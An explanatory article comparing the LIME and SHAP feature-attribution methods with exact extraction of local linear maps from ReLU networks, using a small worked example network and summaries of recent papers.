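# Feature attribution with LIME and SHAP, compared with exact extraction from piecewise-linear networks

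## What a feature attribution is and what a ReLU network computes

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input a number meant to show how much it mattered to that output. It is part of explainable AI, a field that tries to make complex models understandable to the people who use or check them. The two best-known methods are LIME (2016), which fits a simple model around the input in question, and SHAP (2017), which divides the output among the inputs by a rule from game theory. Both work on almost any model. A neural network made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, is exactly linear within each of many regions of its input space, so anyone who has its weights can instead work out the exact linear formula that holds at a given input.

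Suppose a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the doctor wants to know why before acting on it. In this example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, the explanation is a short list of symptoms with weights: sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A loan officer looking at a credit score is in much the same position. Each has one case and one score, and wants to know which features mattered, and by how much, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts it.

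Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x1, …, xd) and returns a number f(x). Each entry in the list is a feature, such as a temperature, an income or the brightness of one pixel. If a model returns several numbers, an attribution explains one of them at a time. A classifier, which sorts cases into classes, usually computes a raw score for each class, called the logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. An attribution can explain either the logit or the probability. With two classes, a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 to about 0.88 and a logit of 4 to about 0.98, so equal steps in the logit make unequal steps in the probability. Ribeiro and colleagues explain the probability, while Sarpong and Commey explain the logit. The choice matters for ReLU networks because their logits are exactly linear within a region, while their probabilities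 in general are not.

### Effects and contributions

"How much did this feature matter?" can mean two things, and a linear model is enough to show the difference. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. One meaning is the feature's effect, which is how much the output changes per unit change in that feature. Here the effects are the weights, 1.05 and 10, so an investor with a spare dollar should put it into the second investment.

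Suppose the investor has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The model predicts $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first and $10,000 from the second. (The paper prints $1,000 for the second, which is inconsistent with its total of $115,000.) These amounts are contributions, the shares of the output credited to each feature, and they rank the two investments in the opposite order from the effects. Both rankings are correct, and the investor can use the effects to decide where to put the next dollar and the contributions to see how much of the prediction comes from each existing investment.

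A contribution also depends on a reference input, which many papers call a baseline. The figures above compare the investor with someone who invested nothing. If the reference is instead someone who put in $90,000 and $1,000, for whom the model predicts $104,500, the predictions differ by $10,500, all of it from the first investment. The second contributes nothing, though its effect is still 10. For a linear model with weights wi and reference input x′, the contribution of feature i is wi(xi − x′i), which *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) treats as the canonical definition. For a nonlinear model, the effect is a slope that varies with the input, and there are several defensible ways to define a contribution.

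The distinction also holds outside toy models. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that weather researchers use as a standard example of chaos. They derived the expected effects and contributions from these equations and compared each explanation method with the matching set. They concluded that the families of methods address different questions and do not approximate one "true" explanation.

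They also found that although the network forecast held-out data almost perfectly (an R² of 0.9999), its effects and contributions could differ most from the physical ones where its forecasts were best. So an attribution can describe the model correctly and still mislead about the system that the model predicts. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that attributions generally reflect associations relative to a chosen reference, and that interpreting them causally requires assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state.

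The terminology in this literature is inconsistent. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) uses "feature effect" and "feature contribution" in the senses given above. Ancona and colleagues call effects "local" and contributions "global". *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, uses "effect" to mean a contribution.

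### The additive form

Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce an explanation of the same shape:

g(z) = φ0 + Σ φi zi

Each zi is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The number φi is the contribution of feature i, and the constant φ0 is the output when every feature is absent. Most models cannot accept a missing input, so in practice a stand-in value replaces each absent feature. An attribution of this form is called an additive attribution.

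With all the switches at 1, the formula should give the model's output, f(x). Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. LIME doesn't guarantee it, though some other methods do. In the investment example, with the $90,000 investor as the reference, φ0 is 104,500, φ1 is 10,500 and φ2 is 0. These add up to 115,000, which is f(x). The constant φ0 has to be the model's output at the reference. Lundberg and Lee's corollary for linear models measures each contribution from the feature's average value but gives φ0 as the model's intercept, so the total doesn't equal f(x) unless the averages, each multiplied by its feature's weight, sum to zero.

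The additive form can match a linear model at every setting of the switches, including those with some features present and others absent, but it generally cannot do so for other models. Take f = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), with zero standing in for an absent feature. The output is 1 with both features present and 0 otherwise. Matching the three zero outputs requires φ0, φ1 and φ2 all to be zero, so the additive form gives 0 instead of 1 when both features are present. With d features, it has only d + 1 numbers to fit 2^d settings. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the five methods they compare can match every setting unless the model behaves linearly. Much of the difference between attribution methods lies in which settings they match.

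### Running the model and reading its weights

Methods also differ in the access they require. LIME only requires running the model on chosen inputs and observing the outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues call it model-agnostic because it treats the model as a black box. It therefore works just as well on a forest of decision trees as on a neural network, or on a model that a company lets outsiders use but not inspect. Kernel SHAP also only runs the model, whereas Deep SHAP works backwards through a network's layers. Gradient methods need the network's derivatives. Exact extraction needs every weight and bias, and works only on piecewise-linear networks.

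With only query access to a model and no other knowledge of it, a person cannot be sure what it does between the inputs they tried. Someone who has the weights can calculate this. But many of the people with the strongest interest in an explanation, such as a rejected applicant or an outside auditor, may not have the weights, in which case they cannot use the exact method.

### ReLU units and linear regions

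A unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the result, z. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit is on when z is positive, in which case it outputs z, and off when z is negative, in which case it outputs zero.

One small network will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

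f(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The input to explain is x = (2, 1). The first unit's sum is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the second unit's is 2 − 1 = 1. Both are positive, so both units are on, and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

The two switches are the only nonlinear part of this formula. If we fix which units are on and which are off, each unit that is on outputs its weighted sum, and each unit that is off outputs zero. The formula then becomes a weighted sum of x1 and x2 plus a constant, which is an affine function. (People in the field mostly call this "linear" despite the constant.) The same holds for any number of layers. When all the switches are fixed, the first layer's outputs are affine functions of the input, the second layer takes weighted sums of those, which are also affine, and so on up to the output.

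The activation pattern at a given input records which units are on and which are off. A linear region is the set of inputs that share a pattern. Throughout that region, the network computes a single affine function, called its local affine map. For a deep network, a product of matrices gives this map in closed form.

With x1 on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical axis, the first unit of the example network is on above the line x1 + x2 = 1, which slopes down through (0, 1) and (1, 0). The second unit is on below the rising diagonal x1 = x2. The two lines cross at right angles at (0.5, 0.5) and divide the plane into four wedges. Both units are on in the right-hand wedge, which contains (2, 1). Only the first is on in the top wedge, and only the second is on in the bottom wedge. Both are off in the left-hand wedge, so the output there is zero.

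The graph of f over this plane is continuous, flat over the left wedge and sloped at a constant angle over each of the others, with creases along the two lines. The nearest crease to (2, 1) is the diagonal, about 0.71 away. If x1 stays at 2 and x2 increases, the second unit turns off when x2 reaches 2, and a different affine function applies from there. If only x1 increases, the input stays in its wedge.

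Points exactly on a crease need a convention. At (1, 1) the second unit's sum is zero, so counting the unit as on or off gives the same output but a different slope. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) defines such a unit as on. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) leaves the creases out of every region. The choice seldom matters for measured data, which almost never land on a crease, but it can matter for round numbers. The origin, a common reference input, lies on the diagonal crease of the example network.

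Hanin and Rolnick distinguish activation regions from linear regions. An activation region is a set of inputs with the same activation pattern, and a linear region is a connected part of input space where the slope does not jump. If a whole layer is off, for instance, the units before it can switch without changing the output, so several activation regions merge into one linear region. Activation regions are always convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it, but linear regions need not be. For typical weights, the numbers of activation regions and linear regions are very close, and much of the literature uses the terms interchangeably.

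Adding layers makes the map of regions more intricate. Sudjianto and colleagues build a toy network whose first layer, like the example here, has two units that cut the plane into quarters along perpendicular lines. They then add a second layer of four units, which brings the total to 22 regions. Each second-layer unit switches on or off along a line that is straight within any one quarter but can bend where it crosses into the next. Six units could in principle produce 2^6 = 64 on/off patterns, so most of these patterns never occur for any input.

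Researchers studied these regions for some years before treating them as explanations. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) and *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) count them to show how much more flexible deep networks can be than shallow ones. LIME and SHAP appeared in 2016 and 2017, before most work that offers the exact local map as an explanation method. When Chu, Hu and colleagues introduced an extraction method called OpenBox in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018), they treated LIME as the method to improve on and described it as the state of the art. Sudjianto and colleagues present their approach as an alternative to LIME and SHAP, which they say rest on crude assumptions. Monke and colleagues test both methods against numbers extracted from the network, which they call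 the ground truth, but they concede that "importance" has more than one meaning and that such a comparison may favour whichever meaning the researcher prefers.

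## Fitting a local surrogate with LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model, called a surrogate, around an input. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum of a few features, and its weights are the attribution. It resembles a tangent to a curve, but LIME estimates it from scattered samples, some of them far from the input, and it usually describes the effect of switching features off rather than changing them slightly.

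### The procedure

To explain the output of a model f at an input x, Ribeiro and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Choose an interpretable representation, meaning a list of on/off switches that each stand for something a person can recognise, such as a word in a document. At x itself, every switch is on.
2. Perturb the input. For each sample, pick at random how many switches to leave on, pick which ones, and turn off the rest.
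3. Query the model. Turn each list of switches, z, back into a full input, u, and record f(u).
4. Weight each sample by its closeness to x, using πx(u) = exp(−D(x, u)²/σ²). Here D is a distance, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.
5. Fit a linear model g(z) to the recorded outputs, using at most K of the switches.
6. Read off the coefficients of g. A positive coefficient means that, among the weighted samples, the output tends to be higher with that switch on.

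In symbols, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises a sum of two terms:

argmin L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

The search runs over a chosen family of simple models, here the linear ones. The first term measures how badly g imitates f near x, as a weighted sum of squared errors:

L(f, g, πx) = Σ πx(u) · (f(u) − g(z))²

The second term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if g has K or fewer nonzero coefficients and to infinity otherwise. Finding the best K switches would mean comparing a huge number of combinations. Instead, they select K with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit those K by least squares. Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression with different weights.

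This objective does not force g to agree with f at x. The input x is at most one of thousands of samples, and the least-squares fit will have an error there if that reduces the errors elsewhere.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers they had restricted to at most ten features per input, so that they knew which features the classifiers used. LIME recovered more than 90% of these features on two sets of product reviews. This is good evidence that LIME can find the features a model relies on, but it doesn't test whether LIME's coefficients have the right sizes.

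### Tables, text and images

LIME follows the same steps for every kind of data, but what each switch controls depends on the data. For text, each distinct word has a switch, and turning it off removes the word. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that its accuracy did not reveal.

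For images, each switch controls a superpixel, a connected patch of similar pixels, and turning it off paints the patch grey. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain why Google's Inception network labelled a photograph of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar". The highlighted patches included the fretboard, which makes the mistake look reasonable. In 2016, explaining each Inception prediction took about ten minutes, while explaining one from a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds with 5,000 samples. Running the model takes up nearly all of that time.

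LIME needs an extra step for tabular data, because a number such as an income has no natural "off" state. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the usual solution in *Explaining the Explainer*. LIME divides each feature's range into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. To make a sample, it picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. A feature's switch is on if the sampled value lies in the same bin as the input's value. If an applicant's income falls in the second bin, the coefficient for income compares that bin with the other three. It is not a slope, so the applicant cannot use it to tell whether earning slightly more would help.

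The choice of switches also limits what LIME can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no set of superpixels can explain because the tone is a property of the whole image. Greying out patches or deleting words can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, a problem LIME shares with many other attribution methods.

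### The example network, fitted twice

The running example is f(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1 − x2), explained at (2, 1), where its output is 5. Suppose that each feature has a switch, and that turning the switch off sets the feature to zero. There are only four possible samples, or masks:

| Switches on | Input | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (2, 1) | 5 |
| First only | (2, 0) | 4 |
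| Second only | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |

With equal weights and no penalty, each coefficient is the average output with its switch on minus the average with it off. The first feature's coefficient is 4.5 − 0 = 4.5, and the second's is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The average output is 2.25, so the intercept is −0.25. The surrogate is therefore g(z) = −0.25 + 4.5·z1 + 0.5·z2. With both switches on, the surrogate gives 4.75 and the model gives 5.

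The surrogate is off by 0.25 on all four masks. The second feature adds 1 to the output when the first is present and nothing when the first is absent, but a weighted sum has only one weight per feature, and the least-squares weight for the second feature is 0.5.

We can instead fit a linear model directly to x1 and x2, without the switches, using only samples from the same linear region as the input. Both units are on throughout that region, so the network computes 2(x1 + x2 − 1) + (x1 − x2) = 3·x1 + x2 − 2. Any three samples that don't lie on one line are enough for least squares to recover the coefficients (3, 1) and the intercept −2, however the samples are weighted. The surrogate then gives exactly 5 at the input.

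The two results differ partly because the coefficients 3 and 1 are effects, while 4.5 and 0.5 estimate contributions relative to (0, 0). They also differ because both of LIME's samples without the first feature lie outside the input's linear region. LIME only queries the model, so it cannot guarantee that its samples stay within one region.

### How the settings change the answer

Sarpong and Commey treat the choice of local neighbourhood as the defining one for LIME and similar methods. The example network is small enough to show how much this and other settings matter. In the table, the "nearer" weights are 1 with both switches on, 1/4 with one on and 1/16 with neither on. The ridge penalty adds the sum of the squared coefficients to the error.

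| Fit to the four masks | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Intercept | Surrogate's output at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 4.75 |
| Nearer masks count more | 4.8 | 0.8 | −0.64 | 4.96 |
| Equal weights, ridge penalty | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Equal weights, one feature kept | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

As the kernel narrows further, the coefficients approach (5, 1), the drops in output from removing each feature alone. They differ from the slopes, (3, 1), because a switch moves a feature all the way to its "off" value however narrow the kernel is.

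In practice, the kernel can only be so narrow. If it is very narrow, only samples with every switch on have appreciable weight, and these carry no information about what any switch does. LIME's default kernel for tables is wide, with a width of 0.75√d for d features. (Garreau and von Luxburg print it as 0.75d.) With that width and the kernel formula above, a sample with half its switches off keeps 41% of the weight of an unchanged one, regardless of d. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, argue that such a wide neighbourhood isn't really local.

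LIME fits tabular data with ridge regression by default. In the example, the ridge penalty halves both coefficients because there are only four samples. If each mask appeared 1,000 times, the same penalty would shrink the coefficients by about 0.1%. A narrower kernel reduces the samples' total weight, which gives the penalty more influence.

The number of samples matters more as features are added. Two on/off features have four combinations, but 20 have more than a million, so 5,000 samples cover less than 0.5% of them. The coefficients then depend partly on which combinations are sampled, and two runs on the same input can give different coefficients. This random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many samples. More samples don't reduce errors that come from the kernel, the bins or the linear form.

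### When LIME misses a feature

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what LIME's coefficients converge to when the model is itself linear, f(x) = a·x + b. This is the easiest possible case, since the right answer is known and simple. They assume bell-shaped training data and no penalty, and they weight samples by the distance between the original feature values. The coefficient of feature j then approaches

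βj = −aj·θj / (αj(1 − αj))

Here αj is the weighted share of samples that fall in the same bin as the input, and θj depends on the bin's edges and the kernel width. The factor multiplying aj is the weighted average of feature j inside the input's bin minus its weighted average outside the bin.

If the model ignores a feature (aj = 0), LIME gives it a coefficient of zero once there are enough samples. Garreau and von Luxburg tested this with f(x) = 10·x1 − 10·x2 and eight irrelevant features, using 10,000 samples and a kernel width of 1. LIME identified the right two features, but with coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. The two features have equally strong effects, but their coefficients differ in size because of where the input's values fall relative to the data and the bins. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that users shouldn't rely much on the sizes of the coefficients.

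Changing the kernel width to 0.53 made the second feature disappear from the explanation. The first kept a nonzero coefficient, so the kernel was not simply too narrow to work. The weighted samples centre on a point between the data's average and the input, and the width determines where. If that centre is in the middle of the input's bin, the averages inside and outside the bin are equal and the coefficient is zero. For a feature with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and an input value of 0.6, the bin runs from 0 to about 0.67. The feature then disappears at a width of about 0.88, however large its weight in the model.

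This failure depends on how LIME measures distance. By default, its sample weights for tabular data depend only on how many switches are off. Given many samples and no penalty, the kernel width then doesn't affect the coefficients for a linear model, but the bins still do. If two normally distributed features have equal weight in the model, one in the top bin gets about 3.9 times the coefficient of one in the bin just above the median. With three bins instead of four, a feature in the middle bin would get a coefficient of zero at any kernel width.

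Garreau and von Luxburg also show that the surrogate's value at the explained input generally differs from the model's, even when the model is linear and the number of samples is unlimited. They guess that the surrogate will do worse on more complicated models, although their formula roughly held for a nonlinear model of Boston house prices.

For text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives large-sample formulas for LIME's coefficients and finds them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that when the model is smooth, each coefficient is close to a sum over its superpixel of integrated gradients, which average slopes along a path. The two methods should therefore largely agree on smooth image models.

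### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists 13 earlier variants of LIME. Nine keep some kind of linear surrogate and change other parts of the method, most often the sampling. Recent proposals also replace the surrogate, and are mostly evaluated by fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's on a set of nearby samples.

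HF-LIME, from Shrestha and colleagues, changes both the sampling and the surrogate model. It draws samples directly from a ball around the input instead of drawing them widely and down-weighting the distant ones, a technique taken from the earlier variant LEMON. It then fits a sum of hinge functions such as max(0, x1 − t), which have the same form as a ReLU unit and let the surrogate bend. In their tests across five datasets, three types of model and six kernel widths, HF-LIME's typical error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON alone cut LIME's error by 47%, so much of the gain comes from better sampling.

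At LIME's default width, the errors for a neural network trained on the Breast Cancer data were 0.985 for LIME, 0.287 for HF-LIME and 0.228 for LEMON. The network's output is a probability, so it ranges only from 0 to 1. A weakness of HF-LIME is that its attribution credits each hinge with its coefficient, even if the hinge equals zero at the explained input and adds nothing to the output there.

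Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a soft decision tree as the surrogate. They grow an ordinary tree on the perturbed samples, convert it into a small neural network whose splits are gradual, and train that network further. To test it, they explained a network with four hidden layers on eight datasets and compared the soft tree with linear and ordinary tree surrogates. They measured fidelity by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate no better than a constant. On California Housing, the soft tree reached 0.960 and the linear surrogate 0.297. The soft tree came first on seven of the eight, but on Ames Housing it scored 0.713 against 0.865 for the linear surrogate.

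The soft tree's explanations also varied more between runs than the linear surrogate's on all eight datasets. The largest difference was on Digits, where the average similarity between repeated explanations was 0.980 for the linear surrogate and 0.816 for the soft tree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that some of this variation could help users find a more insightful explanation. That seems optimistic, since a user with two different explanations has no obvious way to tell which is better.

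*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) also uses a linear surrogate, but fits it to the decision boundary, the surface where the model's predicted class changes. The method starts from 150 points near the input and pushes each one just far enough to change the predicted class, then pushes it back until the original class returns. Each resulting pair straddles the boundary, and a logistic regression fitted to the pairs approximates it. Across six datasets and three network types, the best version averaged an R² of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME. The fastest version took 0.12 seconds on a plain network, about as long as LIME (0.11 seconds).

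The comparison isn't quite like for like, because Khadka and colleagues scored each method on samples from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's coefficients also describe something different, namely what separates the two classes at the nearest boundary. If the input is far from that boundary, a ReLU network may have different slopes at the two places, so ABLE's coefficients could differ a lot from the effects at the input. The slopes at the boundary may well be more useful to a rejected applicant who wants to know what would change the decision.

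### Why a good average fit can still be wrong

A surrogate can match every sample and still be wrong at the input. Suppose someone explains the example network at (2, 1) with four samples, each two units away along one axis. The outputs are 11 at (4, 1), 0 at (0, 1), 8 at (2, 3) and 3 at (2, −1). The linear function 2.75·x1 + 1.25·x2 − 1.25 reproduces all four exactly, so its R² is 1. At the input it gives 5.5 instead of 5, and its slopes are (2.75, 1.25) instead of (3, 1). Two of the samples lie beyond the creases that bound the input's region, which can't be detected from the fit.

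Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) measured how often LIME's surrogate fails to match the model's output at the explained input. They trained ReLU networks on 16 datasets, explained ten inputs from each, and allowed each surrogate five nonzero coefficients. The surrogate differed from the model at the explained input in all 160 cases. The average gap per dataset ranged from 0.026 to 0.783, for outputs on a scale from −1 to 1. In seven of the 80 classification cases, the gap exceeded 1, which is half the distance between the two class labels.

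Their alternative, which they call a probabilistic linear explanation, forces the surrogate to equal the model's output at the input and minimises the average error subject to that constraint. In the four-mask example, the constraint changes the coefficients from (4.5, 0.5) to about (4.67, 0.67), with an intercept of −0.33. The total squared error over the masks rises from 0.25 to 0.33, so the surrogate that matches the model exactly at the input has worse average fidelity.

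Koriche and colleagues found the same trade-off in their experiments. They also measured what they call relevance error, which is how far the model's output for the original input differs from its outputs for perturbed inputs that the surrogate scores the same. On Nomao, the dataset with the largest gap, LIME had a lower fidelity error than their method (0.190 against 0.224) but a higher relevance error (0.405 against 0.225). LIME's relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the last. On the four datasets where they varied the sample size, LIME had a higher relevance error even with 100,000 samples than their method had with 100.

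Their framework was designed around relevance, so it's not surprising that their method does well on that measure. But the gaps at the input don't depend on the choice of measure, and they are hard to defend in an explanation of that particular output.

Even a surrogate with the right output at the input can have the wrong slope there. For example, a few ReLU units can produce a function of one variable that rises with slope 1 everywhere except within 0.05 of zero, where it falls with slope −1. A straight line fitted to samples spread evenly between −1 and 1 has a slope of about 0.85 and an R² of 0.99, and it gives the right output at zero. But a small increase from zero lowers the function's output, while the surrogate predicts a rise. For a change of half a unit from zero, only the surrogate's slope has the right sign. A fidelity score cannot determine which slope a user needs, because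 that depends on how large a change the user has in mind.

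## Dividing an output with Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's coefficients depend on the kernel and the penalty, and they need not add up to the model's output. SHAP starts from the same on/off switches but replaces those choices with a formula from game theory. Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the features as the members and the model's output as the winnings.

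### Averaging over every order

The formula needs a value function v, which gives the output v(S) when only the features in a coalition S are present. In the running example, absent features take their values from one reference input. SHAP usually averages the output over many reference inputs drawn from the data instead.

Suppose the features arrive one at a time in a random order. Each arrival changes v, and the size of the change is that feature's marginal contribution. Its Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all d! orders:

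φi = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks feature i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. Musco and Witter (2024) note in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that the fractions add up to the same total for every coalition size.

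For the example network at (2, 1) with reference (0, 0), the output is 0 with no features present, 4 with only x1, 0 with only x2, and 5 with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order of arrival | x1 adds | x2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 4 | 1 |
| x2, then x1 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The attribution is (4.5, 0.5). The constant φ0 is 0, so the total is 5, the network's output. With equal weights and no penalty, LIME gave the same two coefficients but an intercept of −0.25.

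With two features, the regression coefficients always equal the Shapley values, but with three they can differ. For f = x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1) with reference (0, 0, 0), each Shapley value is 1/3. An equally weighted regression gives each feature a coefficient of 1/4 and predicts 0.5 at the input, where f is 1.

### What the axioms settle

Shapley proved that this is the only formula with four properties, known as axioms:

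- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the output with every feature present minus the output with none.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same contribution.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of others, its contributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The running example shows why these properties allow only one answer. Its value function is the sum of two simpler games, one worth 4 whenever x1 is present and one worth 1 only when both features are present. In the first game, x2 is a null player, so x1 gets all 4. In the second, the two features are interchangeable, so each gets 0.5. By linearity, x1 gets 4.5 in total and x2 gets 0.5. Any value function is a sum of games of this kind, one for each coalition, so the same argument works for any number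 of features.

The proof takes the value function as given. If the reference is (1.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 0), the output there is 3 and the Shapley values at (2, 1) are 1.5 and 0.5. Both attributions satisfy all four axioms, each for its own value function, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

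The theorem also doesn't show that a user needs a division with these properties. In the example, the features produce one unit of output only when both are present, so the symmetry axiom gives each feature half. That is a reasonable convention for sharing credit. But someone who wants to know how the output changes when x2 rises slightly needs the slope, which none of the axioms concern.

### What Lundberg and Lee added

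Researchers used Shapley values to explain models well before SHAP. Lundberg and Lee discuss three earlier methods. One retrains a linear model on every subset of the features, while the other two keep the trained model and sample replacement values for the absent features. They connect these methods with LIME and with two methods that work backwards through a network, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation.

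They also restated the uniqueness theorem for additive attributions, adapting a 1985 result by Peyton Young. The theorem requires two properties besides local accuracy, called missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero attribution. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions all rise or stay the same, the feature's attribution must not fall. Once the rule for turning switches into inputs is fixed, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME with its usual settings therefore violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

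The name "SHAP value" covers more than one quantity. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using a conditional average, the expected output given the values of the features present. To estimate it, they usually assume that the features are independent, which changes the quantity when the features are dependent. According to *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025), KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP typically compute the simpler version that assumes independence.

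To test whether the rule matches intuition, Lundberg and Lee asked people online to divide the credit in two small games. In one, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and together they win $1 for each correct answer by the best scorer, or $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because the two higher scorers split the first $4 equally and the best scorer alone adds the last dollar. In the other, a sickness score is 5 with fever or cough alone but 2 with both.

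People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the competing methods. This is some evidence that Shapley's rule feels natural to people when they can see the whole game, though only 30 people answered one question and 52 the other. The questions didn't test whether SHAP values help anyone understand a model with hundreds of features.

### KernelSHAP as a regression

KernelSHAP computes Shapley values with a weighted regression much like LIME's. It chooses the contributions that minimise

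Σ w(|S|) · ( v(∅) + Σ φi − v(S) )²

The inner sum covers the features in S, and the outer sum covers every coalition except the empty one and the full one. The contributions must also satisfy a constraint: they have to add up to v(all) − v(∅). The weight for a coalition of size s is

w(s) = (d − 1) / ( C(d, s) · s · (d − s) )

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size.

It isn't obvious that this gives Shapley values, but the proof is short. Setting the derivatives to zero under the constraint gives, for any two features i and j,

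φi − φj = Σ [ |T|! · (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] · ( v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) )

where T runs over the coalitions that contain neither feature. Subtracting Shapley's formula for j from his formula for i gives the same expression. The regression and the formula therefore agree on the difference between every pair of features. The constraint makes them agree on the total as well, so they must agree on every feature.

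In the running example, only the two single-feature coalitions remain in the sum, with equal weights. KernelSHAP minimises (φ1 − 4)² + φ2² subject to φ1 + φ2 = 5. The targets 4 and 0 sum to one less than 5, so the solution adds half to each, which gives (4.5, 0.5).

With four features, the weight on one coalition compares with LIME's default as follows, using the kernel formula and width from the previous section:

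| Features present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | infinite | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | infinite |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 1 |

LIME gives more weight to samples that resemble the input. KernelSHAP's weights are symmetric and are largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full, where a feature acts almost alone or joins almost all the others. With 15 features, a coalition of one gets 1,716 times the weight of a coalition of seven. The infinite weights are equivalent to constraints that force the regression to match the model at the input and at the reference. KernelSHAP's objective has no complexity penalty, so it doesn't shrink coefficients or drop features to keep the explanation short.

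This makes KernelSHAP less local than LIME. It gives the empty coalition, in which every feature takes its reference value, as much weight as the explained input.

### Why linear models and trees are easy

Shapley's formula has 2^(d−1) terms for each feature, which is more than 500 million when d is 30. For a linear model, one term is enough. Adding feature i changes the output by wi(xi − x′i) whichever other features are present, so the average over coalitions is the same number. With many reference inputs, the average of their values for feature i replaces x′i.

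Shapley values are easy to compute for decision trees for a different reason. A tree's output is a sum over its leaves, and an input reaches a leaf only if it passes every test on the path there. Suppose that, on one path, *a* features pass only with their values from the explained input, *b* features pass only with their reference values, and any others pass with either. A mixed input then reaches the leaf only when all *a* features have their values from the explained input and all *b* features have their reference values.

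Counting the orders in which this happens gives the answer. Each of the a features gets the leaf's value times (a − 1)!·b!/(a + b)!. Each of the b features loses the leaf's value times a!·(b − 1)!/(a + b)!. Because Shapley values are linear, these amounts can be summed over leaves, trees and reference inputs. The computation grows with the size of the trees and the number of reference inputs, instead of doubling with every feature. TreeSHAP, the standard algorithm for tree models, uses this kind of structure.

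Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, extend the idea to any value function that multiplies together one factor uj for each feature present. Give every feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1. When feature i arrives at time t, each other feature has already arrived with probability t, independently of the rest. The expected product is therefore the product of the expected factors:

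φi = (ui − 1) · ∫ Π (1 − t + t·uj) dt

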